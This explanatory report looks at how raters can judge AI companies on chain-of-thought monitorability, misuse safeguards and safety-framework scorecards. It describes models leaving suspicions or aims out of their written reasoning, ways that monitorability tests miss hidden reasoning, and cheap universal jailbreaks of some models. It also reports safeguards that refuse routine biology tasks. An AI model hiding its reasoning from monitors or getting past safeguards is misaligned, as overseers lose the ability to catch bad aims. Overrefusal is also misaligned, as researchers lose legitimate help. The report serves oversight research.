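The earliest known case of Anthropic exposing a model's reasoning to graders during training concerns Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, attributes the exposure to unclear priorities, as Anthropic had apparently not decided whether it wanted to keep graders away from the reasoning. A pilot risk report on the model revealed the exposure, and Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying the matter. Redwood does not say what share of training was affected.

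A technical error exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to training pressure in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed the error and reported it in the model's system card.

Another error went unnoticed for longer. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the code that assigns rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score responses by how well people would like them. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gives it only for Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't explain in the passage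 reporting the error how it was found, and has redacted some nearby details to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not encoding hidden information in its choice of words. The test does not show whether the model left anything out of its written reasoning.

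Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It adds that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its case for the model's safety, and took more care over the parts it did rely on. That is a fair point in the company's defence, but it also means a rater would have been wrong to give Anthropic credit for the feature.

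### What OpenAI found

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. It had some grounds for this. OpenAI's models often openly described their intention to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that people at the company were working hard to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. OpenAI had also published research against grading models' reasoning, and its GPT-5 system card described a "commitment" to keep that reasoning as monitorable as possible. A well-informed rater would probably have given OpenAI full credit.

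OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when a grader has access to the chain of thought, and ran it over past training. It found that this had happened with several released models. Redwood Research's assessment of OpenAI's report, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, discusses two of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though Redwood was unsure whether that meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only part of it.

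OpenAI concluded that the fault had probably done little harm, based mainly on two checks. It compared graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning, and found no measurable difference. It also tracked the models' results on its own tests of monitorability, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and the result didn't change, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

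The tests come from a set of 13 that OpenAI had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Some add a hint or make another change to a task and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change altered the model's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether a monitor can tell which one the model followed. Still others check whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated. The overall score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

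### What a steady score can miss

The reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Learning of the fault had raised the reviewer's concern about releasing the affected models, and the evidence removed 80% of that increase. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for either line of evidence to detect.

Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that it wanted power for itself in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the affected grader, and that the grader penalized it only in those episodes. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or about 15 in every million episodes. (Redwood's review gives 150 in a million, which seems to be a mistake.) The model might learn never to write this again, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score would barely change. Even if one in every thousand cases of cheating became invisible to the monitor, a score of 0.855 would fall only to about 0.854.

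The comparison of graders would miss it too. OpenAI's graders with and without access to the model's reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If such graders normally disagree 3% of the time, as Redwood thinks plausible, nobody would notice a further 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood roughly guesses that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 1% of 1.5% of that would still be 1.5 billion tokens. How much training it takes to change a model's reasoning is an open question, and OpenAI treats the total amount of training as commercially sensitive.

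OpenAI partly answered this with several experiments in which it deliberately put training pressure on the reasoning. All but one used more episodes than the fault had affected in any released model, and various properties of the reasoning didn't change. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. However, training pressure might remove rare admissions of bad aims faster than it changes those properties.

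Redwood put the chance that this had happened at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal attempts to do damage. But it would no longer provide early evidence that something was wrong with the models' aims, and the reasoning of later models trained on their outputs could lack that evidence too.

### Evidence that a company keeps to itself

At several points OpenAI told the reviewer that a problem was unlikely but could not share its reasons. The review describes three ways to treat such assurances. If the reviewer assumes that the missing evidence would support the company, OpenAI's report looks very reasonable. If the reviewer ignores unsupported claims, the report looks a bit worse, and this is roughly how the reviewer arrived at the 80%. If the reviewer assumes that OpenAI picked its evidence to persuade, the report is "absolutely not convincing".

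A rater has to make the same choice, usually without being able to question the company. The bare claim that graders never read the reasoning fails under all three standards, because OpenAI itself reported that they did. The rater still has to assess the claim that the reasoning can be monitored despite this.

| Treatment of unshared evidence | Credit to OpenAI for preserved monitorability | Effect on companies |
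|---|---|---|
| Assume the best | Full | Publishing evidence earns nothing extra |
| Ignore it | Partial, and more for GPT-5.4 Instant, for which OpenAI repeated the training | Each published result can earn more |
| Assume the worst | None until outsiders can check for selective reporting | Only access for outsiders helps |

For a public rating, ignoring unsupported assurances is usually the best of these. The rater doesn't have to guess whether the company is honest, and a company that wants more credit can get it by supporting its claims. Assuming the worst makes sense when a mistake could do serious harm, for instance if a company proposed to run a dangerous model with its readable reasoning as the main protection. The rater has to apply the same standard to every company. A rater who assumes the worst about OpenAI's data but accepts a rival's ticked survey box at face value rewards the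 rival for publishing nothing.

The Future of Life Institute's rule is to treat official reports as truthful, which is milder than assuming the best. Reviewers accept what a company has reported, but they don't have to assume that there is favourable evidence for it.

### How many episodes to check

Some of these faults were easy to find. Redwood estimates that a few hours' work would have exposed the larger error when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that in a couple of weeks one person could have built a process to catch such errors somewhat reliably before training. The simplest method is to pick episodes at random and look at exactly what the grader received.

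If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes, a random sample of *n* episodes contains at least one affected episode with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 8% of samples, a check of 100 random samples has about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing it, and so finds it about 99.98% of the time. The same check would find a fault that appears in 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time.

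| Share of episodes affected | 100 checked | 1,000 checked | 30,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking, if the share is of all its episodes) | 78% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% (the smaller Opus 4.6 fault, at most) | 1% | 10% | 95% |

These figures assume that the person checking knows a visible chain of thought counts as a fault, which may not have been clear to everyone at Anthropic. They also assume a sample from the whole of training, but a company that checks before its first big training run may not yet have a representative set of tasks.

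A clean result needs careful wording. If 100 random episodes show no fault, a rater can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 3% of all episodes. The statement "We checked and found nothing" could therefore be true of a company whose fault is twice as common as GPT-5.4 Thinking's apparently was.

Redwood suggests concentrating checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, which could reveal a rare fault without a larger sample. If all the affected Opus 4.6 episodes had fallen within the last 1% of training, they would have made up as much as 1% of the episodes there, and a sample of 100 from that part would have had up to a 63% chance of including at least one.

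Redwood also proposes a stronger test, which can be automated across a very large number of episodes. The tester changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode and sends both versions to the grader. If the reward differs, the reasoning is affecting the score. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so the tester must first measure that variation and then look for larger differences. For a developer, this is better than asking engineers whether the grader has access, because it measures how the reasoning affects the grader's scores and would catch a route from the reasoning to the grader that nobody remembered building. It can still miss a grader that reacts only to rare sentences, unless the tester deliberately inserts them.

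A rater can't run this test without the company's graders, but can ask how many episodes the company tested, how it chose them, what kinds of changes it made and what the largest unexplained difference in reward was. Redwood asked OpenAI for a similar figure, the average difference in reward between graders with and without access, divided by how much rewards usually vary. A company could publish that number without revealing how its graders work.

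### Credit for owning up

Outsiders know about these faults because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic reported them in risk reports and a system card. OpenAI searched old training runs, showed Redwood a draft and revised it to answer the reviewer's most important questions. A company that never looked for such faults has none to disclose, and could place above both in a simple ranking. As in Lyon and Maxwell's model of environmental reporting, firms that are penalized for disclosing bad news can learn to withhold it.

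Still, disclosing a fault doesn't repair the model, and Anthropic's larger error shows that it doesn't always prevent the next fault. Redwood thanked the company for its openness and in the same post called its processes inadequate. A rater can similarly mark the affected models down on the feature and give separate credit for an automatic check that finds such faults. A company that has described no check should get no credit for either the feature or the check.

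### Ungraded reasoning can still mislead

A model can become hard to monitor even if its developer keeps every grader away from its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned partly from the transcripts of earlier models, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of indirect pressures like these and only in small part because of the accidents.

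There is also direct evidence that models leave things out of their reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview didn't write in its reasoning that it suspected a test, but tools for examining its internal workings showed that it did. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons. It claims only that a model probably can't do much complicated step-by-step thinking about a subject it leaves out of its written reasoning.

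That claim depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and newer models can do more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with such an instruction, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, concludes that many of the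 properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected.

OpenAI's view has changed too. In December 2025 it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to meaningfully damage monitorability, though it had examined only two training runs. In March 2026 it found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expected the company's models to become harder to monitor as they grew more intelligent. They found that models which predict text better before reinforcement learning can reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase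 a model's control over its reasoning. They call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but both results suggest that models will become harder to monitor. These effects can occur even if no grader reads the reasoning.

Some training on the reasoning may make it easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. If a rating gave credit only for leaving the reasoning alone, a company would score lower for using this method. Such a rating would also leave out other choices that affect monitorability, such as model size and reasoning length. In OpenAI's 2025 tests,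 a smaller model allowed to reason for longer could come close to a larger one in ability and be easier to monitor, though it cost more to run.

Measured monitorability is therefore a better basis for credit than a promise about graders. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all the leading companies to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI has also released its monitorability tests, except those that depend on private or restricted data. An outside tester would need a model's full reasoning to use the released tests, because a summary may omit the sentence that matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives outside evaluators access to the chain of thought if they need it.

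## Misuse safeguards that companies cite as proof of safety

Misuse safeguards are among the few design features that outsiders have tested repeatedly, because anyone with an account can ask a model for help with a weapon and see what it answers. By contrast, outsiders can't see which graders read a model's reasoning during training. Misuse safeguards have become more important since 2025, as leading developers have relied on them to justify releasing models that might otherwise help someone make a biological weapon.

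### From weak models to guarded ones

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to help with anything terrible, or because safeguards stop it from helping. For biological weapons, the first argument became hard to defend once models began to outscore specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well people and models can troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Anthropic reported that Claude went from underperforming the experts to comfortably beating them within a year. Such scores make it hard to rule out that a novice with a chatbot could build a weapon, though they don't prove it, because building one also takes materials and practical skill.

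By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and had cited safeguards against misuse. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) concedes that without safeguards, advanced models could make it easier for bad actors to develop biological weapons.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's refusals and filters, but it still makes the older argument that the model's weapons-related knowledge is below the company's own safety thresholds. The same document reports a score of 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), about three times the experts' average.

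### The usual layers

The first layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Some companies reinforce it with instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. The second layer is misuse filters, often called classifiers, which are usually separate models. The third is account checks, which let a company monitor use, ban people who repeatedly attempt misuse, and give vetted scientists wider access. Finally, the company has to keep the model's weights from being stolen, because a thief could retrain and run the model as freely as anyone can with released weights.

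Each layer has weaknesses. A filter that reacts to alarming words can miss a hazard hidden in a data file. A ban stops working if the person opens another account. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI banned the suspect in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting eight months before the attack, and that the suspect then evaded detection with a second account.

Counting layers of safeguards doesn't show how well they work together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) but doesn't say which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

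### Anthropic's classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make such a weapon. The main threat to these safeguards is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past them on most harmful requests of a given kind. A method that works on only one request is much less useful to an attacker who needs answers to a long series of questions.

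Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers in a contest, asking 183 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built another. It reported that the new classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. It then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

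Anthropic has published far more about this filter than most companies publish about theirs, including a failure. But Anthropic designed the contests and judged the answers itself, and the filter protected an older model than the one the company later released.

Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak through a private bounty programme. According to the Future of Life Institute, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on five biological questions, also under a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes give outsiders a reason to attack the safeguards, and the company can fix the weaknesses they find. The public learns how many attacks succeeded only if the company publishes the number.

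In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published an independent comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. It sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

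That is good but limited evidence for Anthropic's claim. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The US government had also been less confident. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* links the government's reaction to fears that people could bypass the safeguards, but notes that officials raised these concerns informally, so raters have no published evidence from them to weigh.

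Strict safeguards also block legitimate research. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the biology software company LatchBio gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that looked routine but concealed a hazard. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both sets. Across all 16 model-software combinations, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which LatchBio attributes to safeguards reacting to the wording of a task instead of the biology. A safeguard that resists jailbreaks well can therefore still be poor at distinguishing dangerous work from ordinary science.

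### xAI's answer rates of 0% to 1%

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported, and published one in August. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote thousands of harmful requests in six languages and had another model judge the responses. Grok 4 answered 0% of the plain requests, and 0% or 1% of those to which xAI had added a jailbreak. These figures are rounded, so 0% could mean anything below 0.5%. The company also described input filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products, but gave no results for them.

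Zach Stein-Perlman, whose scorecards came up earlier, reviewed these claims in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. About a week after xAI published the figures, Grok 4 still gave detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin when asked directly. It stopped within days, apparently because xAI had started filtering certain words and the model sometimes refused on its own.

Stein-Perlman suspected that xAI's test requests were unrealistic, perhaps because they openly stated an intention to do harm. The model card gives this some support by describing the requests as "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. It also states that Grok 4 refuses only when the intent is clear, so a request for instructions to make a nerve agent that gives no reason may fall outside both the test and the policy. In that case, the 0% could be accurate but a poor measure of what a dangerous user could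 get.

A second objection is that an average over a fixed list of requests doesn't measure what a persistent person can do. Suppose a company tries 100 jailbreaks, and one always works while the rest never do. The answer rate is 1%, but anyone who finds the working jailbreak can get any request answered. Even if every attempt had a separate 1% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would probably succeed. Stein-Perlman therefore wanted xAI to report results on public test sets, plan how to notice and respond to successful attacks, and have skilled people attack the safeguards. xAI's own standard for release was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted requests. The company didn't specify whether that included jailbreaks or, as Stein-Perlman later added, whether Grok 4 had met the standard.

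xAI had not replied when Stein-Perlman republished the review, though it later published the instructions against misuse that it had apparently added to the system prompt. Its next reports kept much the same approach. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filter and jailbreak tests that used the company's own collections of single messages. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the rates for harmful requests were still between 0% and 2%. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, the rate had gone from 14% for Grok 4 to 30%.

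FAR.AI's test then produced very different results for Grok 4.5. Developing an attack that worked in every field tested cost an estimated $58, and developing one for cyberattacks alone cost an estimated $24. Some of the components came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. Two weeks later, xAI reported that the same model had complied with 0.73% of the jailbreak attempts in xAI's standard tests.

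Both results could be correct. xAI measured the average success rate of a collection of attacks, while FAR.AI measured how easily an attacker could find one that worked nearly every time. Only the second measurement helps a rater much in judging the risk from a determined attacker. xAI may also have changed its safeguards between the two tests.

xAI's figures for Grok 4.6 show why the choice of test matters. Compliance with xAI's standard jailbreaks fell to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, a public test set, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Grok 4.6 refused all of xAI's own dangerous biology requests. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the model refused only 59.2% of LatchBio's disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of its routine ones. LatchBio combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

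This was still the best result LatchBio had recorded, and Grok 4.6 was the only model above 50% on both measures. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* attributes nearly all the refusals to the model itself, which often detected mismatches between a cover story and the files. It also reports a significant improvement over versions of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio had tested earlier. xAI deserves credit for that improvement, but the test used disguised tasks rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.6 would resist the attacks that broke Grok 4.5.

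### The virology refusal figures

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index scores models on refusing hazardous virology questions. Experts chose questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that a model should refuse, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs the test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3, Grok 4.3 scored 43.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0.

Lower scores on this indicator are better, but the Future of Life Institute defines it as the rate at which models refuse, which would make 100 a perfect score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* instead describes it as a measure of how useful a model is at answering questions it should refuse. On that reading, Opus 4.7 gave useful answers to roughly 42% of these questions, and GPT-5.5 to 84%.

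Neither organisation specifies whether the companies' filters were on during the test. If they were, a score of 84.0 means that most hazardous questions got past all the safeguards OpenAI had in place for that kind of access. If they were off, the score measures only the model's own refusals, not the filters on which OpenAI bases much of its case for safety.

LatchBio found that the company's filter blocked 40% of routine biology tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused 4%. It would be odd if a filter that sensitive let through 84% of hazardous virology questions. The Center for AI Safety's test may have bypassed the filter, or the filter may treat short questions differently from long research tasks. A company may also deliberately leave some of these questions unblocked because legitimate virologists need the answers.

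SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a similar case at Google. BioTIER has 542 expert-written prompts, including some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. During three months of testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added blocking outside the model, and it still answered as many harmless prompts as before. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse less, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Safety ratings that cite a refusal score should therefore include the test date as well as any filters outside the model.

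The companies also rank differently when the tester attacks the safeguards instead of simply asking questions.

| Company | Virology refusal score, May 2026 (lower is better) | FAR.AI's estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42.3 (Opus 4.7) | Over $14,000 (Fable 5) |
| xAI | 43.9 (Grok 4.3) | $58 (Grok 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 84.0 (GPT-5.5) | Over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
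| Google DeepMind | 99.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The columns mostly cover different models, so the table can't show how well one score predicts the other. Still, a rater with only the virology scores would have put xAI level with Anthropic and well ahead of OpenAI.

Reporting two scores, one for the model alone and one for the product people use, would remove much of the ambiguity. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, also from FAR.AI, asked companies to publish results both before and after safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, also asks for results for each major way of accessing a model, since a company may protect them differently. This matters for xAI, which in 2025 described filters on "all product surfaces" for Grok 4, but for Grok 4.6 claims additional filters only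 on "some deployment surfaces", without listing them.

### Withheld details and confidential review

Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their misuse safeguards secret. A description of what a filter looks for helps people evade the filter, and a list of test questions about weapons is dangerous. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that results from testing before release need its approval to protect confidential information.

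Outside testers also withhold details of their tests. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to developers and verified researchers. For other tests it runs privately, SecureBio reports only summary figures so that companies can't tune their models to particular tasks and make the results less reliable.

These are much stronger reasons to withhold methods than to withhold results. Attackers can't repeat an attack just from knowing how many hours or dollars it took. Publishing a ranking does have a real drawback, because attackers can use it to choose which product to try first. But they can also learn that by trying several products, while a buyer or regulator without test results has only the companies' descriptions.

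Confidential review allows outside scrutiny of methods that a company keeps secret. OpenAI gave the UK government's AISI its policy on biological content, the design of its monitoring system, the reasoning of its monitor models and prototypes of its safeguards. A reviewer with this access can look for weaknesses that would take months to find without it. But OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards report about outside tests, and some findings stay private because the government testers prefer it. A rater may therefore know that a review took place without knowing what it found.

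"External testing" can also mean testing a model's dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind gives outside evaluators a model without the safeguards relevant to their field. This is the right way to find out how dangerous the model could be, but it provides no evidence that the safeguards work.

According to Stein-Perlman, xAI removed a third-party finding from the Grok 4 model card a day or two after publishing it, without announcing the change. In the first version, xAI reported that AISI had tested the model without safeguards and found a plausible risk, as with other leading models, that it would help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. The later version left out this finding and AISI's name. It kept the statement that third-party testing had found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks, but readers couldn't tell who had done the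 testing. Stein-Perlman didn't know why xAI made the change but found it somewhat suspicious.

xAI claimed that no "motivated non-state actor" could steal its critical model information. The claim was hard to believe, partly because Elon Musk said a week later that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI could show the details of its security to an auditor, who would then comment on it publicly without revealing them.

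AISI has already published results of this kind for misuse safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI did not reveal the methods. It also did not name the models, so a rater could not use the results to credit or mark down either developer.

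## Company scorecards that ask for published proof

A rater who can't test a company's safeguards can still decide in advance what published evidence will earn credit, and apply the same rule to every company. Two scorecards do this in enough detail for readers to check individual scores. SaferAI grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks, and a group of university researchers looked for public evidence that companies had kept their promises to the White House.

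*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), written for SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best mark on every criterion would have scored 54%. The standard is deliberately demanding because the researchers adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

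Companies without a framework don't appear, so Mistral, which has published nothing, avoids the kind of bad score that Cohere got for a thin document. Mistral, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and four others had promised to publish a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not done so, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed only the same twelve companies in December 2025.

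### Description, proof and outside checks

Stelling and colleagues grade two main kinds of safeguard. Containment measures are the security that stops people from stealing a model's weights, and deployment measures, such as misuse filters and monitoring, limit what users can do with the model. For both, the appendix sets out three criteria:

- **Description (60%).** The company defines its "planned or already implemented" measures precisely for each level of protection it says it needs.
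- **Proof (40%).** The company shows in advance that the measures are sufficient. The appendix gives the example of experiments showing that a certain amount of refusal training would achieve 99.9% resistance to jailbreaks.
- **Outside verification (no fixed weight).** The company has a process for independent experts to confirm that the measures are sufficient. If its mark here is higher than the weighted average of the other two, it replaces that average.

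The table gives each company's marks for description, proof and outside verification, in that order, followed by the resulting score. All figures are percentages.

| Company | Containment marks | Containment score | Deployment marks | Deployment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50, 25, 25 | 40 | 50, 25, 10 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 50, 25, 25 | 40 | 50, 25, 25 | 40 |
| G42 | 50, 10, 10 | 34 | 50, 0, 25 | 30 |
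| Meta | 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 25, 25, 0 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 25, 25, 0 | 25 | 50, 25, 0 | 40 |
| Microsoft | 75, 10, 10 | 49 | 25, 25, 0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 90, 50, 0 | 74 | 25, 25, 0 | 25 |
| xAI | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 25, 10, 0 | 19 |
| Nvidia | 50, 0, 0 | 30 | 25, 10, 0 | 19 |
| Magic | 10, 0, 0 | 6 | 25, 0, 0 | 15 |
| Naver | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10, 10, 0 | 10 |
| Cohere | 25, 10, 10 | 19 | 25, 0, 0 | 15 |

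No company's mark for outside verification was high enough to replace its average, so removing that criterion would not change any score in the table. The twelve companies earned about 78% of their credit here for description.

Amazon, for example, scored 74 for containment, which is 0.6 × 90 for description plus 0.4 × 50 for proof. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards, which earned the 90% for description. The 50% for proof came from Amazon's use of formal methods, mathematical checks that a component behaves as specified, on some of its security systems. Without any proof, Amazon would have scored 54, still the highest of the twelve.

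Containment makes up 35% of half of one of the four equally weighted dimensions, or about 4.4% of the overall score. Amazon's 74% on containment therefore contributes about 3 of its 18 overall points. Amazon did much worse on deployment because it listed measures such as refusals and output monitoring without specifying which ones apply to which models.

Anthropic got half marks for describing its containment measures. It set out six categories of security for its ASL-2 tier of protection but gave only general aims for the stricter ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, so the detailed part of the framework described weaker protections than those models needed.

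### Credit for tests that companies promise to run

Stelling and colleagues concluded that no company proved its deployment measures sufficient, but gave six companies a score of 25% for proof. Their appendix allows partial credit for having a process to gather evidence. Amazon and Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models with the safeguards in place, and Anthropic promised to stress-test its safeguards. OpenAI only listed assessments it might carry out. This partial credit made up 10 of the 25 points in the deployment scores of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

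Proving that a safeguard is sufficient requires a target. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so companies could hardly have earned full marks for such proof.

Tests that companies have already run may earn no credit. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so the results of Anthropic's public jailbreak contests could not improve its mark. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, did count system cards and research papers. The researchers changed the rule because a paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to a continuing practice, and because counting publications would have favored companies that publish a lot. This is a sensible way to grade commitments, but a company can earn more credit for promising to test a filter than for publishing a test of it.

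Companies can also easily withdraw a promise. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of companies' safety claims, argues that the companies will probably abandon their plans for stronger security because it is expensive, and points out that their policies explicitly allow this.

Stelling and colleagues concede much of this. They say their method may overrate a company that makes detailed commitments but follows through poorly, and underrate one that does more than it writes down. They also check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of low scores but a weaker defence of high ones, since a company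 could earn a high score by writing a better document.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than the five the researchers consider leading developers. The researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

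The scale's wording makes the scores easy to misread. A score of 100% requires that "implementation is exemplary", though the researchers saw only documents. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier release of the scores, therefore reported that 100% meant a company's implementation of its measures was exemplary.

### Points for public evidence

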